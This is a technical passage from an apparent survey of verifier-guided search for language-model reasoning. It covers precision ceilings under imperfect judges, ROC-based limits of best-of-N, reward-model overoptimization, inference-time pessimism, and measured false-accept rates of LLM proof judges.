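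A judge's correlation with a trusted score can mislead for a similar reason. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

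Most of the variation, 74% in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, was between prompts. GPT-5's scores partly reflected which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. It also gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs. The prompts were general chat, where quality is a matter of degree, so these figures don't transfer directly to mathematics. But in mathematics too, comparisons across prompts can overstate how well a judge chooses among answers to the same prompt. Iyengar found a small effect of this kind on SWE-Bench Verified, where the judge ranked a working fix above a failed one 79% of the time when the two could be for different bugs and 75% when they were for the same bug.

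### From one question to many

The formula applies to a single question, but published results are averages over hundreds. Suppose half the questions in a test have a base rate of 0.39 and the other half 0.01, for an average of 0.2. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the ceilings are 0.85 and 0.08, which average 0.47. Putting the average base rate into the formula gives 0.69, which is too high. The error is always in this direction if *t* is greater than *f* and both stay fixed, because each equal increase in *p* raises the ceiling by less than the one before.

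Real questions vary in difficulty at least this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a typical set of MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

When questions vary in difficulty, an answer that the judge accepts late is also less likely to be correct than one it accepts early. On a single question with known rates, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whether it is the first candidate or the tenth. But when the question's difficulty is unknown, nine rejections are evidence that it is hard. In the two-group example, an answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 69% of the time, while one accepted only on the tenth is correct 15% of the time.

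*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this to collecting training data. The probability that an accepted answer is wrong is (1 − *p*)*f*/*s*, where *p* is the probability that an attempt is correct, *f* is the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and *s* is the fraction of attempts the judge accepts. If the first acceptance comes only after *N* attempts, the observed acceptance rate is about 1/*N*, so the estimated probability that the accepted answer is wrong rises with *N*. The hardest problems in the dataset are therefore likely to have the least reliable answers. For the same reason, a large search can be less useful than a small one if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

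The assumption of fixed error rates may also fail, because a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers overall may accept none on most questions and most of them on a few. This is likely when answers are short. Suppose a multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong option that accounts for 62.5% of the generator's wrong answers, and the judge always accepts that option but no other wrong one. Then *f* is 0.625 on this question, whatever the judge's average. With *p* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.26.

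Iyengar lists duplicated answers among the things the formula does not model. But duplicates needn't break independence when candidates are sampled separately with the same settings. They mainly make it wrong to use an average *f* in place of the question's own *f*. Tree search and repeated revision are more serious exceptions because their candidates share steps, and a mistake in a shared step appears in every candidate that contains it.

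Iyengar turned the formula into a planning method called SPLIT. The user first collects a small pilot set of labelled attempts, typically 8 to 64 on each sample question. SPLIT uses these to estimate how the base rate and the judge's error rates vary between questions, and how often different generators fail on the same questions. It then predicts the success of each way to divide a budget among generators, samples and judge calls, and picks the best. On seven benchmarks, variants of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

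This is good evidence that the formula ranks options well, but weaker evidence that it predicts success rates, because an error shared by every option leaves the ranking unchanged. On one set of programming problems, the largest prediction error averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget, while the chosen option was only 0.2 to 1.2 points below the best.

### Best-of-*N* and the top of the scale

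So far the judge has only accepted or rejected answers, whereas best-of-*N* uses a finer score. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that best-of-*N* also has a ceiling, whose height depends on the judge's behaviour at the very top of its scale.

They use the ROC curve. A score becomes an accept-or-reject verdict once someone chooses a threshold. A low threshold accepts nearly everything, so the true accept rate *t* and the false accept rate *f* are both close to 1. Raising the threshold lowers both, ideally *f* much faster than *t*. The ROC curve plots the true accept rate *T*(*F*) against the false accept rate *F* for every threshold. It runs from the top right corner, where the judge accepts everything, down towards the origin, where it accepts almost nothing.

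Rejection sampling uses one point on this curve. Its accuracy equals the precision at the chosen threshold, and it needs 1/*s* candidates on average. For the judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, accuracy is 0.69 with an average of 3.8 candidates, whereas a fixed batch of four reached only 0.48 in the earlier table. A fixed batch sometimes contains several candidates the judge would accept, of which only one is used, and sometimes contains none. Rejection sampling draws candidates until the judge accepts one. Dorner and colleagues proved that it does at least as well as best-of-*N* for the same average number of candidates if the ROC curve is concave (bends downwards throughout). They also showed that reinforcement learning with a fixed accept-or-reject reward approaches the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling when the penalty for changing the generator shrinks to zero.

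Best-of-*N* depends on the whole curve. It fails when the top-scoring candidate is wrong. Assuming for now that no two scores tie, we can calculate the probability of this in three steps.

1. Pick one of the *N* candidates. It is wrong with probability 1 − *p*.
2. Let *F* be the share of wrong candidates that would score higher than this one. For a randomly drawn wrong candidate, *F* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
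3. Another candidate scores lower with probability *ψ*(*F*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *T*(*F*)). All *N* − 1 others do so with probability *ψ*(*F*)^(*N* − 1).

Averaging over *F* and adding up the *N* candidates gives the formula of Dorner and colleagues:

accuracy of best-of-*N* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*N* ∫₀¹ *ψ*(*F*)^(*N* − 1) d*F*

For a perfect judge, *T*(*F*) = 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is coverage.

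When *N* is large, *ψ*(*F*)^(*N* − 1) is close to zero except where *ψ* is close to 1, and that happens only when *F* is close to 0. So only the part of the curve near the origin still matters. If the curve starts at the origin with slope *T*′(0), then *T*(*F*) is roughly *T*′(0)*F* there, and the integral gives

limit = *pT*′(0) / (*pT*′(0) + 1 − *p*)

This is the earlier ceiling with *t*/*f* replaced by the slope *T*′(0), which is the ratio of true to false accept rates at the strictest thresholds. Rejection sampling approaches the same limit as its threshold gets stricter.

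The exception is a curve that starts above the origin, which means that some correct candidates score higher than any wrong candidate can. With enough samples, one of these correct candidates will appear and rank first, so accuracy approaches 1. This holds even if the judge rejects most correct answers at a threshold strict enough to reject every wrong one.

Iyengar's version of the result covers judges whose marks often tie. If ties are broken at random, the accuracy of best-of-*N* approaches the precision of the highest mark the judge ever gives as *N* grows. Suppose the judge from the running example uses three marks.

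| Mark | Share of correct candidates | Share of wrong candidates | Precision at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Middle | 30% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.03 |

Accepting anything above "low" gives *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 as before, with an accuracy ceiling of 0.69. Choosing the answer with the highest mark instead gives an accuracy of 0.50 with four candidates and 0.74 with 16, and approaches 0.75 as the number of candidates grows. The finer scale helps only because "high" marks are more reliable than "middle" ones. If the judge gave its highest mark mainly to confident, well-written wrong answers, best-of-*N* would fall below the ceiling for random choice among accepted answers.

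In Iyengar's results, the highest values of the combined score from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* were evidently trustworthy for mathematics but much less so for science. On the 500 MATH problems, choosing the candidate with the highest combined score succeeded 86% to 93% of the time for 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it succeeded about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per candidate.

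### Why a small search doesn't predict a large one

A curve fitted to the results of best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-8 can mispredict the accuracy with 1,000 candidates, and the strict and lenient judges show why. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-*N* at *p* = 0.2, with ties broken at random.

| Candidates | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
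| 4 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With two candidates, both judges give the same accuracy. Accuracy at *N* = 2 is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × AUC, and both judges have an AUC of 0.75. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. But the accuracy limit as *N* grows depends on the bottom left corner of the ROC curve, and AUC gives very little information about that corner.

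Dorner and colleagues proved a stronger result. For any judge whose limit is below 1, and any finite range of *N*, there are two other judges that match its best-of-*N* accuracy as closely as desired over that range, one with a limit of 1 and the other with a limit of 0. One way to construct them is to add a new top mark that goes to one candidate in 100,000. In a search with 100 candidates, the new mark appears about 0.1% of the time, so it hardly affects the measured accuracy. In a search with millions of candidates, it appears almost every time and determines the answer. Accuracy then tends to 1 if only correct candidates receive the mark, and to 0 if only wrong ones do.

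If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy never falls as *N* grows, so it can't collapse to 0. But the limit still can't be predicted from small-*N* results, because any such results are consistent with a limit of 1.

Even with an ordinary judge, the cap on search can go unnoticed until the number of candidates is large. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability *p* = 0.01 and the judge accepts a correct answer with probability *t* = 0.9. Compare a judge that never accepts a wrong answer with one that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. With 10 candidates and a random choice among those accepted, both succeed 8.6% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the first succeeds almost always and the second 90% of the time. Iyengar proves that, in general, a false-acceptance rate of *f* lowers the success rate of a search over *N* candidates by at most *Nf*, so false acceptances have little effect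 on a small search.

Dorner and colleagues also tested the theory on school and competition mathematics, using Qwen3 and Llama models both to write answers and to score them from 0 to 10. For each of a few questions, they scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve, and predicted the accuracy of both kinds of search. The predictions matched the simulated searches very closely, but the simulations resampled the same 1,000 answers used to estimate the ROC curve, so the match mainly confirms the algebra. On one question, several judges gave almost the same results up to *N* = 3 and then diverged.

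The results on whole test sets are more informative, because the theorems don't strictly apply to averages over questions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good judges when the search used few samples, but Qwen3-32B became noticeably better as the number grew. Comparing them only on small searches would have missed this difference.

Knowing the error rates helps predict how well search will do, but not in every case. Iyengar compared SPLIT's forecasts with those of a power law, a standard curve for extrapolating results from small samples. For searches of up to 8,192 candidates, using simulated accept-or-reject verdicts on real mathematics and programming answers, the average error was 1.9 points for SPLIT and 7.6 for the power law. With real unit tests, the errors were 2.1 and 2.8. SPLIT did worse for searches that kept the highest-scoring software fix, with an error of 3.3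 points against 1.6. Those forecasts depend on the few highest-scoring candidates, and a small pilot contains hardly any of them.

### What the ceiling leaves open

The ceiling applies when the generator and judge are fixed and the judge makes the final choice. Changing any of these conditions can raise the ceiling.

A better generator raises *p*. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, increasing *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 0.69 to 0.90. But the judge's error rates may change too, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot. Using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the basic unit tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

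This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce more false positives on the same problems, because the two studies used different measures. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With false accept rates of 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The tests accept a far larger share of the strong model's wrong programs, but it writes so few of them that its ceiling is still higher.

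Revision can raise *p* without changing the model. If the generator uses criticism to turn weak attempts into candidates that are correct half the time, the ceiling is again 0.90, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, because a revision that responds to the judge's objections may remove what the judge noticed without fixing the mistake. Having the same judge recheck the answers it accepted helps less than the odds formula implies, because a judge that wrongly accepted an answer once is likely to accept it again.

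If a judge never gives its highest score to a wrong answer, its ceiling is 1, even if it seldom gives that score. This is difficult to verify. If a judge gave the top score to none of 1,000 wrong answers, its true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a question with *p* = 0.001, that rate would keep the ceiling below 0.25 even if every correct answer received the top score.

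The last way to avoid the ceiling is to let something other than the judge make the final decision. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci study searches in which a noisy score that takes little compute decides only which candidates go to an exact checker that takes more. The search stops when the checker accepts a candidate, so errors in the score add computation but don't make the final answer less accurate. With the running example's judge as the filter, finding a correct answer takes an average of 5.6 candidates and 1.4 calls to the checker. Without the judge, it takes 5 candidates and 5 calls. The filtered search needs extra candidates because the judge rejects some correct answers, and more than one call because it accepts some wrong ones.

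Dughmi and colleagues' method adjusts the numbers of candidates and checks as it learns how hard a question is. They tested it on HMMT problems and programming tasks for which at least one sampled candidate was correct. It solved all of them, using on average 2.9 times less compute on the HMMT problems and 5.5 times less on the programming tasks than the most efficient fixed plan that also solved them all. The guarantee requires an exact checker during the search. A formal proof assistant can provide one once someone has stated the problem correctly in its language. The HMMT experiment used an answer key, which nobody has for an open question.

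## Can more search make the chosen answer worse?

At the precision ceiling, extra candidates stop improving accuracy but don't reduce it. Accuracy can also fall as the number of candidates grows. In best-of-*N*, this happens when the judge gives its highest scores disproportionately to wrong candidates, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong candidate with a top score.

Suppose the judge from the running example, with *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, uses these three marks.

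| Mark | Share of correct candidates | Share of wrong candidates | Precision at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% | 2% | 0.11 |
| High | 89% | 8% | 0.74 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.03 |

Fewer than 2% of candidates get the top mark, so a small batch rarely contains one, and best-of-*N* usually returns a candidate marked "high". With a large batch, best-of-*N* nearly always returns a top-marked candidate, which is usually wrong. The next table compares best-of-*N* with a random choice among all candidates marked "top" or "high".

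| Candidates | Best-of-*N* | Random choice among "top" and "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Both columns use the same judge and candidates. Accuracy levels off with the random choice, but with best-of-*N* it peaks at ten candidates and ends up below that of a single attempt.

The ROC curve of this judge is not concave. Each mark contributes one straight segment, whose slope is the share of correct candidates that receive the mark divided by the share of wrong candidates that receive it. From the top mark down, which is the order of the segments from the origin, the slopes are 0.5, 11.1 and 0.11. On a concave curve they would never increase. Whenever the top mark has lower precision than the next one down, the accuracy of best-of-*N* must eventually fall as *N* grows.

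### Overoptimization of reward models

Researchers call it overoptimization when true quality falls while the score being optimized keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for general instructions, where quality is a matter of degree. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they then chose responses by proxy score, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

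To describe the curve, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen responses depart from the generator's usual output. For best-of-*N* it is

KL = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

With *d* = √KL, the gain in gold score fitted

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). The team chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

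The formula implies a slow decline, because *d* grows very slowly with *N*. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, a search with 60,000 would keep about 91% of the peak gain, and the gain would fall to zero at about 50 billion.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise does not explain a decline, because if the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, and the gold score and noise are independent and normally distributed, choosing a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score suggests. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so gold scores declined less with them.

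In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how much training data the proxy needs. With *M* labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*, the gain grew roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). For best-of-*N*, *K* is about log *N* − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows at most roughly in proportion to *M*. Beyond that point, the gain levels off in their formula, but they warn that further optimization risks a decline. Both experiments used reward models that output only a number, so their curves may not apply to judges that write out a critique.

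### Why a large batch finds the judge's errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound that explains how judge errors that are rare in a generator's ordinary output can become common among the answers best-of-*N* returns. Let *ε*² be the average squared difference between the judge's score and true quality over the generator's ordinary output. Best-of-*N* can return any particular answer at most *N* times as often as the generator writes it, so the average squared error among returned answers is at most *Nε*², and the average error is at most *ε*√*N*. If *ε* = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound allows an average error of 0.1 with 100 candidates and 1, the largest error possible, with 10,000.

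Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, with quality on that scale, the whole bound is

shortfall from the ideal ≲ *C*/*N* + √(*Nε*²)

The first term falls as *N* grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term rises. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-*N* does lose about √(*Nε*²). This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict when more search with a particular judge will start to make the chosen answer worse.

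They call *C* the coverage coefficient, which is different from coverage in the sense of pass@*N*. It compares an ideal way of answering, *π*\*, with the generator, *π*:

*C* = average of *π*\*(*y*)/*π*(*y*) over answers *y* drawn from *π*\*

A large *C* means the ideal relies on answers the generator rarely writes. For a question with right and wrong answers, one natural ideal is the generator's output with the wrong answers removed. The ratio is then 1/*p* for every correct answer, so *C* is 5 when *p* = 0.2.

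In best-of-*N*, the single number *N* sets both how much computation the search uses and how far it trusts extreme scores. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, inference-time pessimism, separates the two by adding a caution parameter *β* (unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' formula). It works as follows:

1. Draw *N* candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff *λ* at which the average of max(0, (score − *λ*)/*β*) over the candidates equals 1.
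3. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (score − *λ*)/*β*). Those below the cutoff get zero.
4. Go through a fresh set of candidates and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible.
5. Return the first one accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from the generator.

Suppose the three marks in the example stand for scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. With *β* = 0.1 and a large *N*, the cutoff is about 0.43. The algorithm accepts every top-marked candidate, 65% of the "high" ones and none of the "low" ones. Because "high" candidates are far more common, its accuracy is 0.67, and drawing more candidates doesn't lower it. Best-of-*N* falls to 0.11 with the same judge. But *β* has to be large enough, because accuracy drops to 0.48 at *β* = 0.01, and at 0.001 the algorithm accepts only top-marked candidates and does as badly as best-of-*N*. The theoretically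 best *β* depends on *C* and *ε*, which the user usually doesn't know.

In the experiments, four reward models chose among answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows how much accuracy changed with 8,192 candidates, compared with a single answer.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-*N* | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-*N* | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
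| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Best-of-*N* did worse than a single answer only with the smallest reward model. It was worse on GSM8K, and 5.6% worse on mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error, even though the comparison used the best *β* for pessimism and a fixed, very large *N* for best-of-*N*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-*N* improves and then gets worse on GSM8K, while another pessimistic method keeps improving.

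### Does a decline occur when answers are simply right or wrong?

For answers that are either right or wrong, the theorem of Dorner and colleagues rules out a decline as long as the ROC curve is concave. Huang and colleagues' theory also favours best-of-*N* here, because the ratio *π*\*/*π* is the same for every correct answer, which makes a well-chosen *N* close to optimal. The same argument applies to proofs if they are either valid or invalid, so the larger advantage they expected pessimism to have on proofs would have to come from partial credit.

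The theorem is correct, but a user can't assume that the curve is concave, because that requires higher scores to be at least as reliable as lower ones on the individual question. A judge can meet this condition over a whole test set but fail it on a question where a plausible wrong answer always gets the top mark. Dorner and colleagues themselves found some non-concavity when Llama-3.2-3B judged answers to a GSM8K question.

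Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a common way for concavity to fail. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with means *μ*_c and *μ*_w and standard deviations *σ*_c and *σ*_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, correct answers usually win in a small batch, while the very highest scores in a huge batch belong to wrong ones. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

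*N*\* = exp((*μ*_c − *μ*_w)² / (2(*σ*_w − *σ*_c)²))

If the mean scores are 2 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, *N*\* is about 3,000. Increasing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 2 reduces *N*\* to about 7. The formula ignores the base rate and is unreliable for small batches, but it shows that the turning point depends strongly on the spread of the wrong answers' scores.

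Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming. In about 71% of the cases they examined, correct answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a wider spread of scores. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually fall as more candidates were added. Yet average accuracy rose with every doubling from 32 to 8,192 candidates for all four reward models with tabulated results. With the smallest, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. On the problems where the team identified a decline, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

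A decline in that subset isn't surprising, given how the team defined it, but it does show that the average can rise even when search does harm on some problems. There was no overall decline, perhaps because the turning points lie beyond 8,192 candidates or because real scores don't follow normal distributions at the extremes. Scores out of 10 can't follow a normal distribution indefinitely, so accuracy levels off at the share of top-scoring answers that are correct.

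A user with labelled answers could repair the judge in the first example by treating "top" and "high" as the same mark, which would restore the plateau at 0.69. Yano and colleagues tried a method that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, assumes the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops sampling once it estimates that the number of samples has passed *N*\*. With the same Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 candidates, the method used 28% fewer samples, left average accuracy almost unchanged, and raised accuracy on the declining subset from 3.7% to 7.9%. The assumption about the means was wrong in 11% of cases.

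### Tree search can discard every good path

A judge's errors can do more damage in tree search, because they affect which partial solutions the generator completes. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. They trained two kinds of verifier that output only a number. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct.

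A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was correct, so the results measure coverage, not the accuracy of a final choice. With one finished solution per problem on GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by the outcome value model lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Beam search did worse even though it generated about eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

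The loss was greater on harder problems, where people have the most reason to use search. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome value model, search with 32 solutions trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 23.9 points on the hardest.

As the search kept more paths, its coverage still rose, but more slowly than coverage from repeated sampling. But when Yu and colleagues kept eight paths at each step and chose them from more and more candidates, coverage stopped improving and in some cases fell.

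To find the cause, they completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the generator had produced valid partial solutions at some step, but the verifier had ranked them all too low to keep. The search can then recover only if a later step corrects an invalid path.

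Choosing partial solutions partly at random kept a valid one more often than strictly following the verifier's ranking. The improvement ranged from 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the test and the amount of randomness. On MATH, the most random setting worked best. The top-ranked partial solutions may have resembled one another and shared the same mistake. If so, a more random selection would be less likely to discard every valid one.

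### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

More search can also be harmful while accuracy is still rising. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −*c*, and no answer is worth 0. Returning an accepted answer is then worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 0.5 when *c* = 1 and 0.8 when *c* = 4.

In the earlier example, half the questions had a base rate of 0.39 and the other half 0.01. With rejection sampling and the same judge, an answer accepted on the first attempt is correct with probability 0.69, one accepted on the third with probability 0.56, and one accepted on the fourth with probability 0.48. At *c* = 1, the search should stop after three attempts, which gives an average value of 0.16 per question. Searching until the judge accepts an answer gets more questions right, but the average value falls to −0.06. At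 *c* = 4, the first attempt isn't worth making.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, using unit tests as the verifier and 200 attempts per problem from Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At *c* = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computation was treated as free. At higher values of *c*, it was sometimes zero. The best limit also depended on the generator. With more attempts, the share of wrong answers among those that passed the tests rose sharply for Llama-3.1-70B, but slowly enough for Code Llama that a much longer search was worthwhile when the penalty for mistakes was small.

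## How accurately do models judge mathematics?

Language models rarely make mistakes when they compare a final answer with a known one, but they make many more when they judge proofs. Published accuracy on proofs is usually between 75% and 90%. The corresponding false accept rates range from under 1% to over 60%, sometimes for the same model, and the false accept rate, rather than overall accuracy, limits the gains from a large search.

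### Final answers

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on questions from recent mathematics papers, in *Beyond Benchmarks*. In August 2026 they replaced their answer-matching program with a language-model judge, because the program needed more and more manual correction as the answers got harder. On the platform's earlier questions, the judge's verdict matched the true label for 99.65% of responses. If half of all the responses were wrong, the judge's false accept rate could be at most 0.7%.

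Without an answer key, the judge has to check the working. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) trained a judge to do this and tested it on solutions to AIME problems. A single verdict was right 94.5% of the time on the 2024 contest. Taking a vote over many verdicts raised this to 97.5%, and gave 96.0% on the 2025 contest. OpenAI's o1-mini, without special training, scored 80.9% and 75.3% on the two contests. The generator solved about 54% of the 2025 problems, so a 4% error rate could mean that the judge accepted up to about 9% of the wrong solutions. The errors also clustered on particular problems. On one problem that the generator usually solved, the judge misjudged 17 of 64 solutions.

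Newer models have replaced all of these, and contests at this level are no longer a good test of judging. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on AIME problems, so a judge that strong could solve the problem itself and compare answers.

Two older results that Gupta and Joshi collected resemble the lenient and strict judges described earlier. On MATH, one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In a different test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At a base rate of 0.2, the precision ceiling would be 0.38 for the first judge and 0.88 for AceMath-7B-RM, which would make AceMath-7B-RM much better for a large search. However, its test used artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a generator's own mistakes.

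### Six datasets and three prompts

In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA published the most detailed study of proof judging so far. They used six datasets because they had found that conclusions from any single one could be misleading.

| Dataset | Contents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| VerProofArena | 204 proofs from three 2025 contests | Judge one proof |
| VerProofBench | 429 contest proofs, marked out of 7 | Judge one proof |
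| VerOPC | About 3,000 training proofs and 292 test proofs | Train judges; judge one proof |
| Challenge-19 | 19 hard problems with whole-number answers | Judge or select solutions |
| SelOPC | 60 problems, 8 proofs each | Pick the best proof |
| SelProofBench | 29 problems, 16 proofs each | Pick the best proof |

They compared three prompts. Under "General Summary", the judge should go through the steps and stop at the first error. Under "OPC", it should forgive small slips that would cost a point or two out of seven, but fail a proof that has any of the faults listed in the prompt. Under "GIMO", it should accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified, and it must not fill gaps itself. They took the majority verdict from five runs on each proof. The table shows the results on VerProofBench, where a proof counts as correct if human markers gave it at least 6 out of 7.

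| Judge | Prompt | *t* | *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | General Summary | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
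| GLM-4.5-Air | OPC | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GIMO | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The *f* column is calculated from the study's precision and recall figures and the share of correct proofs, which its accuracy figures imply is about 22%. A judge that rejected every proof would therefore be about 78% accurate, compared with 89% for GPT-OSS-120B with the OPC prompt.

For GPT-OSS-120B, changing the prompt from OPC to GIMO cut the true accept rate to a third and the false accept rate to about a twentieth. At a base rate of 0.2, that would raise the precision ceiling from 0.71 to 0.94, but rejection sampling would need about 18 candidates per acceptance instead of 5. Researchers often summarise precision and recall by their harmonic mean, F1. It is 76 with OPC and 41 with GIMO, so a researcher who chose by F1 would pick the wrong prompt for a large search.

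Part of the gap between prompts may come from different grading standards. A human marker can give 6 out of 7 to a proof that skips a routine step, and the same proof can fail under GIMO's wording. The table then counts an error even though the judge followed its instructions.

VerProofArena has an even smaller share of correct proofs, and precision there was lower for most combinations. With General Summary, only 18% of the proofs that Qwen3-30B accepted were correct, although it accepted almost every correct one. GPT-OSS-120B had a precision of 42% with General Summary, 46% with OPC and 94% with GIMO.

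On a set of Challenge-19 solutions, half with correct final answers and half with wrong ones, GPT-OSS-120B with the OPC prompt accepted 50% of the solutions with correct answers and 8% of those with wrong answers. Some of the correct-answer solutions it rejected may have had flawed reasoning, since the labels were based only on final answers.

### GPT-5 and the 48 wrong proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried to automate their marking with GPT-5 in its high-reasoning mode. They collected 24 proofs of each of the two hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), all written by GPT-OSS, a considerably weaker model. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them.

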